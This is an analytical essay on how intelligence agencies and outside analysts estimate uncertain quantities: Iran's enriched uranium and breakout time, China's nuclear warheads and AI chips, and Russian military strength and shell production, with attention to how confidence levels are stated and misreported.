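The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. According to Euronews (2025), the agency based the figure on information from Iran, inspections up to the day before, and estimates from the plants' past operation.

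Uranium enriched to 60 percent contains about 265 kg of uranium-235 per 440.9 kg. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. Dividing 265 by 25 gives 10.6, the source of the widely quoted "ten bombs".

The number of weapons could be lower or higher than ten. If the plant's waste is 20 percent uranium-235, as in the table, the stock yields 252 kg at 90 percent, enough for nine weapons. If each weapon needed only 15 kg of uranium-235, the same 252 kg would be enough for fifteen. The count also leaves out Iran's less enriched uranium. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) gives the whole stockpile as 9,874.9 kg, and every 620 kg at 5 percent could make another weapon after much more enrichment work.

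PBS reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that Iran could build as many as ten bombs if it decided to, and added that this did not mean it had one.

### A precise figure that went stale

The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, according to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. Iran has not let inspectors examine this stock since the bombing. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the agency was still using the figure of 440.9 kg, along with 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium that it could not locate either. (These add up to less than the 2025 total, probably because they cover only uranium in the form of gas.) Precision to a tenth of a kilogram was justified on 13 June 2025, but since then some of the uranium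 may have been buried or lost, and Iran may have enriched some of it further.

Grossi wrote in the same report that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. This statement describes what inspectors know and gives no probability that Iran has moved uranium to a secret site, although a hurried reader could take it as an accusation.

Breakout time also depends on how many centrifuges Iran can run, and the IAEA had less information about this even before the war. Iran had stopped carrying out its 2015 nuclear agreement and removed the agency's monitoring equipment, and the IAEA (2025) reported in May that it had lost track of centrifuge production. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the June strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at three sites. Iran International's *June strikes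 destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) quotes the institute's conclusion that this left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at those plants.

The words "at those plants" matter because even a few centrifuges elsewhere would change the estimate. If Iran had kept just 220, one for every hundred it lost, and each did 5 SWU a year, they could turn 60 percent uranium into one weapon's worth in about three weeks. If Iran had no working centrifuges, its breakout time would be undefined until it built some. Iran Watch (2025) therefore calculated several scenarios, each with a different assumption about what Iran had hidden or salvaged. This is more useful than a single figure because readers can see which assumption produces which result.

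More recent evidence has not settled the matter. In June 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) noted that the IAEA could not report the size or location of the stock, or the state of the centrifuges. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the IAEA has also become "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the agency inspect. But Grossi said in October 2026 that nothing indicated Iran had tried to repair the bombed plants.

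### The 2007 estimate

What Iran's leaders wanted was a separate question, and the American agencies' most careful public answer to it dates from November 2007. Treverton (2013), in *The 2007 NIE on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a case study for the CIA, reprints the key judgments. The main ones were:

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003 | High |
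| It had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| At a minimum, it was keeping open the option to develop weapons | Moderate to high |
| It would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon at some time in 2010–2015 | Moderate |
| It could eventually produce nuclear weapons if it decided to | High |

The agencies stated the range of dates unusually well. They gave late 2009 as the earliest possible date by which Iran would be technically capable of making weapon-grade uranium, and called that date "very unlikely". The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran was unlikely to have this capability before 2013, and all the agencies accepted that it might take until after 2015. A reader could draw a rough probability curve from these dates. Nobody can check how accurate the estimate was, though, because Iran never tried to use the capability.

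Other sentences were harder to use. The agencies had "low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material, so the reader cannot tell how likely they thought the import was. They had high confidence that Iran had stopped mainly because of international pressure, but a few lines later they wrote that this was "probably" the reason. Henry Kissinger pointed out that American troops had taken Baghdad shortly before the halt, and that fear of invasion might explain it equally well. If he was right, Iran's caution might not last once the American army was tied down in Iraq.

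The first judgment overshadowed the others. A footnote to it defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret enrichment, which excluded the declared enrichment at Natanz. But the UN sanctions were aimed at that declared enrichment, which was also the slow part of getting a bomb. Weapon design was well-understood engineering, so how soon Iran could get a weapon depended on how fast it accumulated enriched material. Treverton found that this point was missing from the key judgments. Readers noticed that the agencies had changed their view of the design work, but not that they had kept their timeline for the material.

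The Los Angeles Times' *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude* gave the confidence levels correctly in the text, but its headline overstated the estimate, in which the agencies wrote that they did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop weapons. World Nuclear News' *Iranian weapons programme halted since 2003* reported that the agencies were "confident" Iran had not restarted its programme, when they had only moderate confidence. Iran's president called the estimate a great victory, and George W. Bush complained that support for new sanctions had faded.

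The drafters had been careful. The estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes, and an annex set out other explanations for the new intelligence. They led with the halt partly because the new Directive 203 required them to draw attention to changed judgments. They also expected only officials who knew the subject to read the estimate, since the Director of National Intelligence had decided against publication. Bush overruled the Director within a week because he feared a leak. The drafters' expectation was risky anyway, because Congress had asked for an unclassified summary the year before, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) points out.

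For years, senior officials repeated the judgment that Iran had stopped an organised nuclear weapons effort in 2003. The IAEA also believes this, although Israel and some experts contend that Iran secretly preserved parts of the effort. The intelligence agencies took about four years to learn of the halt, and they admitted that they might not quickly detect a restart.

### "Not building a nuclear weapon"

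In March 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Iran Times (2025) observed that many news reports presented this as a new position, although US intelligence agencies had held it since 2007.

*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared* (Gabbard, 2025) treats Iran's decision on whether to build a nuclear weapon separately from its stock of enriched uranium. Gabbard said the stock was at its highest level and was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. She also said Iranians were discussing nuclear weapons more openly, which had probably encouraged those who wanted one. She gave no confidence level, so her listeners could not tell whether the evidence had improved since the 2007 estimate,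 which expressed only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme.

She also did not estimate how long Iran would need to build a bomb. According to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, the agencies thought before June 2025 that Iran could probably enrich the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months. That is compatible with her testimony that Iran was not building one, because a country can remain a few months from a weapon for years without deciding to build it. A president would also have needed to know how soon the agencies would notice if Khamenei changed his mind, and neither the testimony nor the estimate covered this. If they needed four months, Iran might already have a bomb by the time they noticed.

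### The first damage assessment

The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June 2025, and President Trump declared Iran's nuclear programme "obliterated". A five-page DIA assessment that leaked within days put the setback at less than six months, according to Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests*. Nextgov's *US strikes didn’t fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says* (2025) reports that a senior DIA official called it a "preliminary, low confidence assessment" and said analysts had not yet been able to examine the sites. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the strikes had set Iran back by years, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whom Just Security describes as the more apolitical of the two, left the question to the intelligence agencies.

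A critic could use the words "low confidence" to dismiss the assessment, and an opponent of the strikes could ignore them. Odds would have shown how much room the DIA left for Hegseth's view, for example a 60 percent chance of a setback of under six months and a 15 percent chance of more than two years. (These figures are invented.)

Part of the disagreement was about which parts of Iran's nuclear programme the bombing had disabled. Most of the enrichment plants may well have been unusable, as the Institute for Science and International Security later concluded, but Iran's access to uranium was a separate question. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* quotes the Israeli Atomic Energy Agency's view that the damage could last "if Iran does not get access to nuclear material". An estimate of "years" is defensible under that condition, but the setback is much shorter if Iran does get access.

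Later American estimates put the time Iran would need to build a bomb at nine months to a year, up from three to six months. That implies a setback of around six months, close to the leaked figure. The agreement doesn't confirm either figure, because both are estimates and nobody has inspected the sites.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A few days later, Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Gabbard stated in written testimony for a March hearing that Iran had made no effort since the previous June to rebuild its enrichment capability. Time (2026) noted that this appeared to contradict Trump directly. Two weeks might be a plausible breakout time for a small hidden plant supplied with 60 percent enriched uranium, but that would give Iran only the material for a weapon,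 and the published testimony gave no indication of such a plant.

Two months into the war, sources told The Straits Times that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, the same estimate as the previous summer. American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, and Iran apparently still had its uranium, about half of which the IAEA estimated was in tunnels at Isfahan. The sources described a broad consensus with some outlying assessments, but gave no probability that the true time lay within the range. Israel had also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, thought their deaths made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. A range only three months wide hardly reflects that added uncertainty.

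The judgment about intention had become outdated even faster. The first strikes of the war killed Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The 2025 testimony had rested on what he had and had not authorised, so it did not automatically apply to his successors. The drafters in 2007 had partly anticipated this problem. They stated their assumption that Iran's leadership would keep its basic structure and goals, and wrote that any decision to give up nuclear weapons was "inherently reversible".

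### The Pentagon's figures for China

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, so its decision to build them is not in doubt. The debate is about how many it has and how many it wants. The Pentagon gives a figure in its annual report to Congress on Chinese military power.

| Report | Warheads | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | Double within ten years |
| 2021 | No new figure | Up to 700 by 2027, at least 1,000 by 2030 |
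| 2022 | Over 400 | About 1,500 by 2035, if the pace continued |
| 2023 | Over 500 in May 2023 | Probably over 1,000 by 2030, with growth to 2035 |
| 2024 | Over 600 in mid-2024 | Over 1,000 by 2030, with growth to at least 2035 |
| December 2025 | Low 600s through 2024 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |

The Pentagon's 2020 projection was much too low. By its figures, China's nuclear arsenal doubled in about two years, and ABC News' *China nearly triples nuclear arsenal since 2020, Pentagon report says* (2024) reported that it had nearly tripled in four years. The forecast for 2030 then jumped to 1,000 warheads and stayed there.

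The Pentagon's forecasts of China's warheads changed more in wording than in number. In 2021 it wrote that China "likely intends" to have 1,000 warheads, which is a claim about China's plans. Its figure of 1,500 for 2035 was an extrapolation, conditional on an "if". By 2023 the Pentagon was forecasting what China "will probably have", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *China sees Russia partnership as crucial to its great-power ambitions*. It still forecast growth until 2035 but no longer gave a total for that year. American estimators had made a similar change in 1960, when they switched from describing possible Soviet missile forces to describing probable ones.

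"Over 1,000" also gives a minimum but no maximum, so a planner can't tell whether 1,100 or 1,800 warheads would surprise the Pentagon. "Probably" gives some indication of how likely China is to pass that minimum, but the December 2025 report's phrase "remains on track" gives none.

The Pentagon wrote in that report that production had slowed, from an estimated 100 extra warheads a year according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but it kept its projection of over 1,000 warheads by the end of 2030. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, asks how a slower rate can produce what the Pentagon still calls a "massive" expansion, and complains that it gave no figure for 2025. Suppose China had 620 warheads at the end of 2024. It would need to add about 65 a year to meet the projection, which a moderate slowdown would allow. At 30 a year, it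 would have only 800. The Pentagon's estimates of "over 600" in mid-2024 and "low 600s" at the end of the year allow only slight growth in between, so it must expect production to pick up again. The report would have been more useful if it had said so and explained why.

The Pentagon was surer about China's motives. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* quotes its view that the build-up is "almost certainly" a response to growing strategic competition with the United States. This is the strongest wording on the intelligence agencies' scale, which is odd because satellites cannot observe motives.

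### Silos, reactors and plutonium

China has built about 320 silos for solid-fuelled ICBMs in three large fields. Commercial satellites can photograph the silos, which makes them the best-known part of the build-up. The number of silos is a poor guide to the number of warheads, because a silo may be empty and a missile may carry more than one warhead. If all 320 silos were full, they would hold 320 warheads at one per missile, or 960 at three per missile. If China plans to keep most of them empty so that an attacker wastes warheads on them, they could hold fewer than 100.

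Until December 2025, the Pentagon had not published an estimate of how many of China's silos were in use, as WHMI notes. It then wrote that China had "likely loaded" more than 100 of them with missiles of the DF-31 class, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Washington Times (2025) mentions a figure of 320 ICBMs to be deployed, which may prove right but assumes that China plans to fill every silo. American analysts in the 1960s could fairly assume that a finished Soviet silo would soon hold a missile, but the Chinese fields had about two empty silos for each loaded one, on the Pentagon's minimum count.

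China's plutonium stock limits how many warheads it can build. In 2017 the physicist Hui Zhang estimated that China had 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, give or take 0.6 tonnes. At 4 kg per warhead, that would be enough for 575 to 875 warheads. The Pentagon's count for 2024 falls within this range, but its forecast for 2030 is above it, since 1,000 warheads would take 4 tonnes. To reach that number, China would need to make more plutonium or use less in each warhead. At 3 kg per warhead, the upper end of Zhang's estimate would be enough for nearly 1,170 warheads.

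Analysts watch two fast breeder reactors at Xiapu, on the coast opposite Taiwan. China describes them as power stations, but a breeder also turns uranium around its core into plutonium well suited to weapons. *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the Pentagon judged one of the two to be finished. If a reactor yielded 150 kg of such plutonium a year, it could supply about 37 warheads annually. That figure is a capacity. To build the warheads, China would first have to run the reactor for long enough, separate the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, and decide to use it for weapons instead of fuel. An outside observer might see the reprocessing plant but would find that decision very hard to detect.

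### How independent are the independent estimates?

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, publishes its own estimates of China's nuclear stockpile. Its researchers count missiles, submarines and bombers, assign warheads to each, and add some for launchers about to enter service. They put the total at about 350 warheads in late 2020, 410 in early 2023, 500 in early 2024 and 600 in early 2025.

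In 2020, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimated that China had 350 nuclear warheads, while the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. The Pentagon counted only operational warheads, whereas FAS included those for missiles not yet in service, so the gap did not necessarily mean that either estimate was badly wrong. FAS gives a single rounded number without a range, but it publishes the count for each type of weapon. A reader who thinks that a missile carries two warheads instead of three can therefore recalculate the total. The Pentagon does not publish such a breakdown.

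The two series have been close since 2023. This agreement supports the Pentagon's figures less than it would if FAS did not use Pentagon reports as part of its evidence. FAS researchers can check silos themselves, and found one of the three fields on commercial satellite pictures in 2021, but they have no comparable way to check the number of warheads.

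## Russia's army before and after the 2022 invasion

In early 2022 the Russian army around Ukraine was far easier to count than China's warheads. American and British intelligence agencies had watched it gather since late 2021 and warned that Russia might invade, which it did on 24 February. American officials also thought that Kyiv, Ukraine's capital, could fall within days, but Ukrainian forces held the city.

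### The warning and the forecast

Governments usually keep such warnings secret, but this time they published them, partly to deter Russia. According to the foreword to a study by Jones (2026), this openness was among the most important ways Washington helped Ukraine.

The public statements first described what Russia could do, and later what it intended to do. Marine Corps Times' *Russia can now attack Ukraine with ‘very little warning,’ Pentagon leaders warn* (2022) reports that on 28 January the Pentagon said Russian forces were ready to strike at short notice. Three weeks later, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade.

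The forecast about Kyiv reached the public only through leaks. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave closed briefings on 2 and 3 February. Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours* cites unnamed congressional sources who said he told lawmakers that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion, and that 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian troops could die. Al Bawaba (2022), citing a social media post, instead gave ranges of 5,000–25,000 Ukrainian and 3,000–10,000 Russian military deaths. The figure of 15,000 is the midpoint of the Ukrainian range, so someone may have replaced the range with its midpoint before the estimate reached the press. But that can't fully explain the difference, because 4,000 is near the bottom of the Russian range.

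Neither version gives the odds that Kyiv would fall. By May the "could" had also disappeared. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Worldwide Threats* (2022), Senator Angus King recalled that officials had told senators "explicitly, Kyiv would fall in 3 days" and Ukraine in two weeks. He may have been thinking of other testimony. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the DIA's director, was less specific, saying senior analysts had thought the war "was not going to go very well" for Ukraine. Without the classified text, outsiders cannot tell whether the original estimate included a probability.

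### From battalions to a forecast

Analysts outside government left a fuller public record. For *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies report, Cohen and O’Brien (2024) collected 181 pieces of analysis, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major media. They sorted the pieces by their claims about the Russian military, the Ukrainian military and the likely course of a war, and discussed the results in three workshops with intelligence analysts, historians and former officials.

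A review of 181 pieces by outside experts found a remarkable consensus that Russia would win quickly. It also found that only 10 to 20 analysts dominated the field, so the pieces contain far fewer than 181 independent judgments. The same people often briefed governments, which makes the apparent agreement between outside experts and the intelligence agencies less surprising.

Most of the analysts started from counts of troops and equipment:

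| | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active troops, November 2020 | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 to 1 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 to 1 |
| Battalions | over 120 | 50–60 | at least 2 to 1 |
| Russian troops near the border and all active Ukrainian troops | 175,000 | 209,000 | 0.8 to 1 |

A common rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Russia had that advantage in total troops but not in the troops it had assembled. The last row is not an exact comparison because many of the 209,000 Ukrainians were not combat troops, but Ukraine could also call up reservists.

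War games turned such counts into forecasts. In RAND's 2017 exercises, Russia attacked the Baltic states with 27 battalions against NATO's 12. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) reports that Russia won the exercises within 36 to 60 hours.

Lanchester's square law, a textbook model of combat, shows how much such forecasts depend on factors that nobody has counted. It assumes that each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemy units still fighting, so a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If 120 Russian battalions fight 55 equally effective Ukrainian ones, the strengths are 14,400 and 3,025. In the model, Russia destroys the whole Ukrainian force and has √(14,400 − 3,025), or about 107, battalions left. With an assumed speed of advance, the model also gives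 a date for the fall of Kyiv.

If fuel shortages and poor command keep half the Russian battalions out of the battle, Russian strength drops to 60², or 3,600. If each Ukrainian battalion is also 20 percent more effective than a Russian one, Ukrainian strength rises to 3,630, and Ukraine narrowly wins. The inventories are the same in both cases. Both adjustments are hypothetical and do not reconstruct anyone's forecast, but satellites could not have measured either factor.

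### What the counts left out

Analysts had some evidence of how well the Russian army worked, but they tended to read it in Russia's favour. They were impressed that 92 percent of Russian air force pilots had fought in Syria, although those pilots had little experience of flying through hostile air defences like the ones they would face in Ukraine. Large exercises showed that Russia could move troops over long distances, but the scripts included few obstacles.

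Prewar studies contained little about logistics and almost nothing about corruption in the Russian forces. *The Economist* mentioned in a 2020 article praising the army's reforms that prosecutors had charged 2,800 military officials with corruption the previous year. Analysts discussed corruption far more often as a Ukrainian weakness than as a Russian one.

Analysts paid much less attention to Ukraine than to Russia. Cohen and O'Brien found fewer than five reports from major think tanks that considered a possible war from the Ukrainian side. Some of what analysts missed could be counted, so the difficulty of measuring morale doesn't explain why it had so little influence. By 2019 Ukraine had doubled its artillery battalions and had the second-largest artillery force in Europe, after Russia's. It had also bought about 7,000 missiles for two new types of anti-tank system.

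A forecast of who will win, which Smith called a net capability, requires good information about both sides. British instructors had trained Ukrainian troops for years and knew a good deal about their quality. The historian Hew Strachan, who wrote the study's foreword, says Britain treated the instructors' reports as a matter of defence engagement and did not use them to judge how ready Ukraine was. In May 2022 the US Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, told senators that the agencies probably still had more insight into the Russian side than the Ukrainian.

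### A plan that broke with doctrine

Some of the analysts had already answered this kind of criticism. A June 2022 article from the Washington think tank CNAS (2022) called the initial Russian plan lunacy. The plan did not match Russia's strategy, doctrine, exercises or past operations, and the invasion had no single commander. Dougherty, a defence analyst, wrote that he and his colleagues had got some things wrong but were mostly astonished by how little the operations resembled the doctrine. On this view, the analysts had judged what the army could do if Putin used it the way its officers had trained to fight, and they could not have known that he would use it differently.

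This is a fair defence of a capability estimate, but few of the forecasts stated that condition. Parts of the plan were also foreseeable. In December 2021 an analyst told the *Financial Times* that Russia could attack on several fronts at once, and 175,000 troops on a front of roughly 1,000 km is only about 175 per kilometre. The plan made sense if Ukraine was about to collapse, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Nine Things Western Analysts Got Wrong About Russia* notes that the Kremlin and Western analysts both expected Ukraine to lose quickly. Analysts who shared that expectation were less likely to notice that the plan was reckless.

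The plan also explains less as the war goes on. Russia withdrew from around Kyiv within weeks and concentrated on the east, but in the autumn Ukraine drove Russian troops back near Kharkiv and retook the city of Kherson. The heavy losses of the first weeks may have contributed to those defeats, so the original plan could still partly explain them.

In The National Interest, the political scientist Peter Rutland reports a broader objection, that wars are too hard to predict for anyone to expect accurate forecasts. He also notes that critics suspect Cohen and O'Brien of wanting to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine. Russia failed to take Kyiv but still held 18 percent of Ukraine in October 2024.

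If wars are hard to predict, forecasters should give substantial probability to more than one outcome. If analysts had put the chance that Kyiv would fall within a month at 60 percent, its survival would hardly have counted as a forecasting failure. Instead, one wrote that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine, and another that the conflict could be "basically over in a day or so". Rutland cites a finding that countries that started wars since 1945 lost 80 percent of them. That figure doesn't show how quickly a capital might fall, but it was a reason to hesitate before predicting an easy victory.

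### Will to fight

At the hearing on 10 May 2022, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the agencies had overestimated both the Afghan and the Russian armies. Berrier replied that the agencies had seen Russia's reforms from the outside but missed the "hollow force" within, which lacked experienced sergeants, leadership training and effective doctrine.

King was more concerned about morale. He said that within twelve months the agencies had overestimated the Afghans' will to fight and underestimated the Ukrainians'. Witnesses had told senators that the Afghan government would last six months to a year after American troops left, but it fell two weeks before the withdrawal ended. King thought Washington would have helped Ukraine earlier if the forecast had been better.

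Berrier answered that no agency assessment had claimed the Ukrainians lacked the will to fight, only that they might lack the capacity. King replied that none had said they had the will either. The Associated Press' *U.S. misjudged Ukraine's will to fight Russia, officials admit* (2022) reports that in March Berrier had admitted questioning the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment on my part". Both of Berrier's statements can be true if the doubt was his own and never appeared in a written assessment. In that case, one of the main people briefing Congress was relying on an assumption that readers of the assessments could not see or challenge.

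The will to fight and the capacity to fight are distinct, since determined troops can still run out of ammunition. Ukrainian brigades in the east started the war with enough for about ten days. But any forecast of Kyiv's fall has to account for will. Suppose the city has a 30 percent chance of falling if Ukrainians fight hard and a 90 percent chance if they don't. The overall chance is 60 percent if analysts think the two cases are equally likely, and 36 percent if they are 90 percent sure that Ukrainians will fight hard.

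Haines told King that the National Intelligence Council was reviewing how to assess both will and capacity and was looking at different methods, but neither she nor Berrier described any. Forbes' *'It's Challenging But We Need To Know'* shows King pressing witnesses on the same question at another hearing.

Haines's forecasts that day proved more accurate than Berrier's. Berrier expected a stalemate in which neither side would break through unless Russia mobilised, but Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv in September, before Russia mobilised. Haines distinguished Putin's aims, which she thought were probably unchanged, from what his forces could achieve. She said they were increasingly unlikely to control both eastern regions, Donetsk and Luhansk, within weeks, and could not extend their land corridor to Transnistria, on Ukraine's western border, without some form of mobilisation. Russia achieved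 neither in the months that followed.

### Counting shells

Some Western officials overestimated Russia's army and then underestimated how much its arms factories could produce. In October 2022 the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said publicly that Russian munitions were running out.

Later estimates from Estonia's foreign intelligence service show why this was reasonable to think. Focus' *У РФ виробництво снарядів зросло у 17 разів*, a Ukrainian article on the service's 2026 report, puts Russia's prewar stock at 20 million shells, rockets and mortar rounds. In spring 2022 Russia was firing up to 60,000 a day, a rate that would have emptied the stock in 333 days. Russia did use up most of the stock within two years, but it cut its firing to 10,000–15,000 rounds a day, reopened idle production lines and built new ones.

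Dagens' *Russia not seeking peace* gives the Estonian estimates of Russian ammunition output as 3.5 million rounds in 2023, 4.5 million in 2024 and about 7 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is more than 17 times the level of four years earlier, which implies about 400,000 rounds in 2021, so a forecast based on prewar output would have been far too low. Because GCHQ's director gave no number, nobody can calculate how large his error was.

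The figure of 7 million includes 2.3 million mortar rounds, 800,000 rounds for tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, and 500,000 rockets. Only the remaining 3.4 million are howitzer shells, which is the number to compare with Western output of artillery shells. The Estonians also estimate that Russia has imported 5–7 million rounds from Iran and North Korea since 2023, but they don't say how likely the true number is to lie in that range.

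According to *Russia has significantly increased production of shells, preparing for new conflicts*, a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, North Korea supplied up to half of the shells that Russia fired at Ukraine in late 2025. Russia would not seem to need so many, because firing 15,000 rounds a day would use about 5.5 million a year, less than it was supposedly making. It may have been saving its own shells to rebuild its reserves, as the Estonians believe, or making too few of the types it needed most. The production estimate may also be too high.

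Estonian intelligence judged Russia "highly likely to be able to replenish" part of its reserves during the war, a statement about capability. Focus translated this as "probably" and reported in its headline that intelligence suggested Putin was preparing for a new war.

Output could still fall, because shell production depends on nitric acid from a few plants. Cazalet (2026) argues in *Russia’s munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer* that production, procurement and recovery should be assessed separately. However, a shortage of one input need not last. Russia's gunpowder industry relied almost entirely on imported cotton cellulose before 2022, but since 2023 it has partly replaced this with wood and flax.

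Recent Ukrainian estimates of missiles and drones are harder to use. Katola (2026), in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, reports Ukrainian military intelligence's view that missile production now keeps pace with use. If so, the stock is steady, but it could be 200 missiles or 2,000. The agency also says that Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year, but Russian factories may deliver fewer.

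## How many AI chips China has

Training an AI model and running it for millions of users both take an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers do this on specialised chips, so the number of chips they have limits how large a model they can train and how widely they can offer it. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of China's AI industry, points out that companies with fewer and weaker chips have to ration them. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and to judge whether the restrictions work, officials need an estimate of how many China has.

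Analysts have no captured chips whose serial numbers they could study, as they had with German tanks. Instead they estimate each source of supply and add the results. One of the fullest public attempts is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article by the newsletter's analyst Aqib Zakaria:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
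| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Analysts measure China's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's value in H100e is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022.

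Legal purchases are the best-documented part of China's supply, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. China legally bought about 1.9 million Nvidia chips, of which about 1.5 million were H20s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 export limits. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so ChinaTalk counts the H20s as 224,000 H100 equivalents. But the H20 has very fast memory, and it is arguably better than an H100 for answering users' requests. An analyst estimating how many users China can serve might therefore count the same chips as 1.5 million H100s, which would add almost 1.3 million to the total.

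### From silicon wafer to finished chip

Chip factories print processor circuits, called dies, on silicon wafers. They discard the defective dies and package the good ones with memory. To estimate a year's output, an analyst needs a figure for each step.

Yield, the share of dies that are good, falls sharply as dies get larger. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, the yield would be 35 percent for a 400 mm² die and 18 percent for a 665 mm² die.

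Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, put two dies of about 665 mm² in its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. Its successor, the 950, has two of about 400 mm². A standard wafer holds roughly 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller. At these illustrative yields, one wafer would supply about 7 chips of the old design or 25 of the new, so an analyst who counted wafers but missed the redesign would underestimate output by a factor of more than three. Packaging causes further losses. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) assumes that a quarter of 910Cs fail during packaging.

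A 910C also needs eight 16 GB stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei could still make from them in 2026:

1. Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It had already made about 300,000 older 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Those contain 6.1 million stacks, and if one chip in five failed in packaging, Huawei used 7.6 million.
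3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough to start 350,000 910Cs and finish 280,000.

The result is sensitive to the first assumption. If Huawei received 70 percent of the stacks, it could finish only 150,000.

The scarcest component limits the number of finished chips, just as a shortage of sheet metal limited production of German flying bombs. Epoch AI thinks that component is currently memory, but Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress that the main near-term bottleneck is making advanced dies (Chan 2026). Which component is scarcest affects the forecast, because extra dies would add little to output if Huawei had no memory to go with them.

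### Official and independent counts of Huawei's output

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an Under Secretary of Commerce, told Congress that Huawei's production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) shortened this to "just 200,000", which turned an upper limit into a single figure. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made 800,000.

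Kessler may have meant only the chips that Chinese factories could make entirely themselves. Huawei had bought dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, through a shell company, and many 910Cs contained them. Grunewald and Fist cite reports of two to three million such dies, enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million 910Cs after packaging losses. If Kessler left these out, his figure and Epoch AI's could both be roughly right. But the lawmakers were worried about China catching up, and chips with Taiwanese dies matter as much to that concern as chips made entirely in China.

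American officials do not seem to have published a comparable figure for 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
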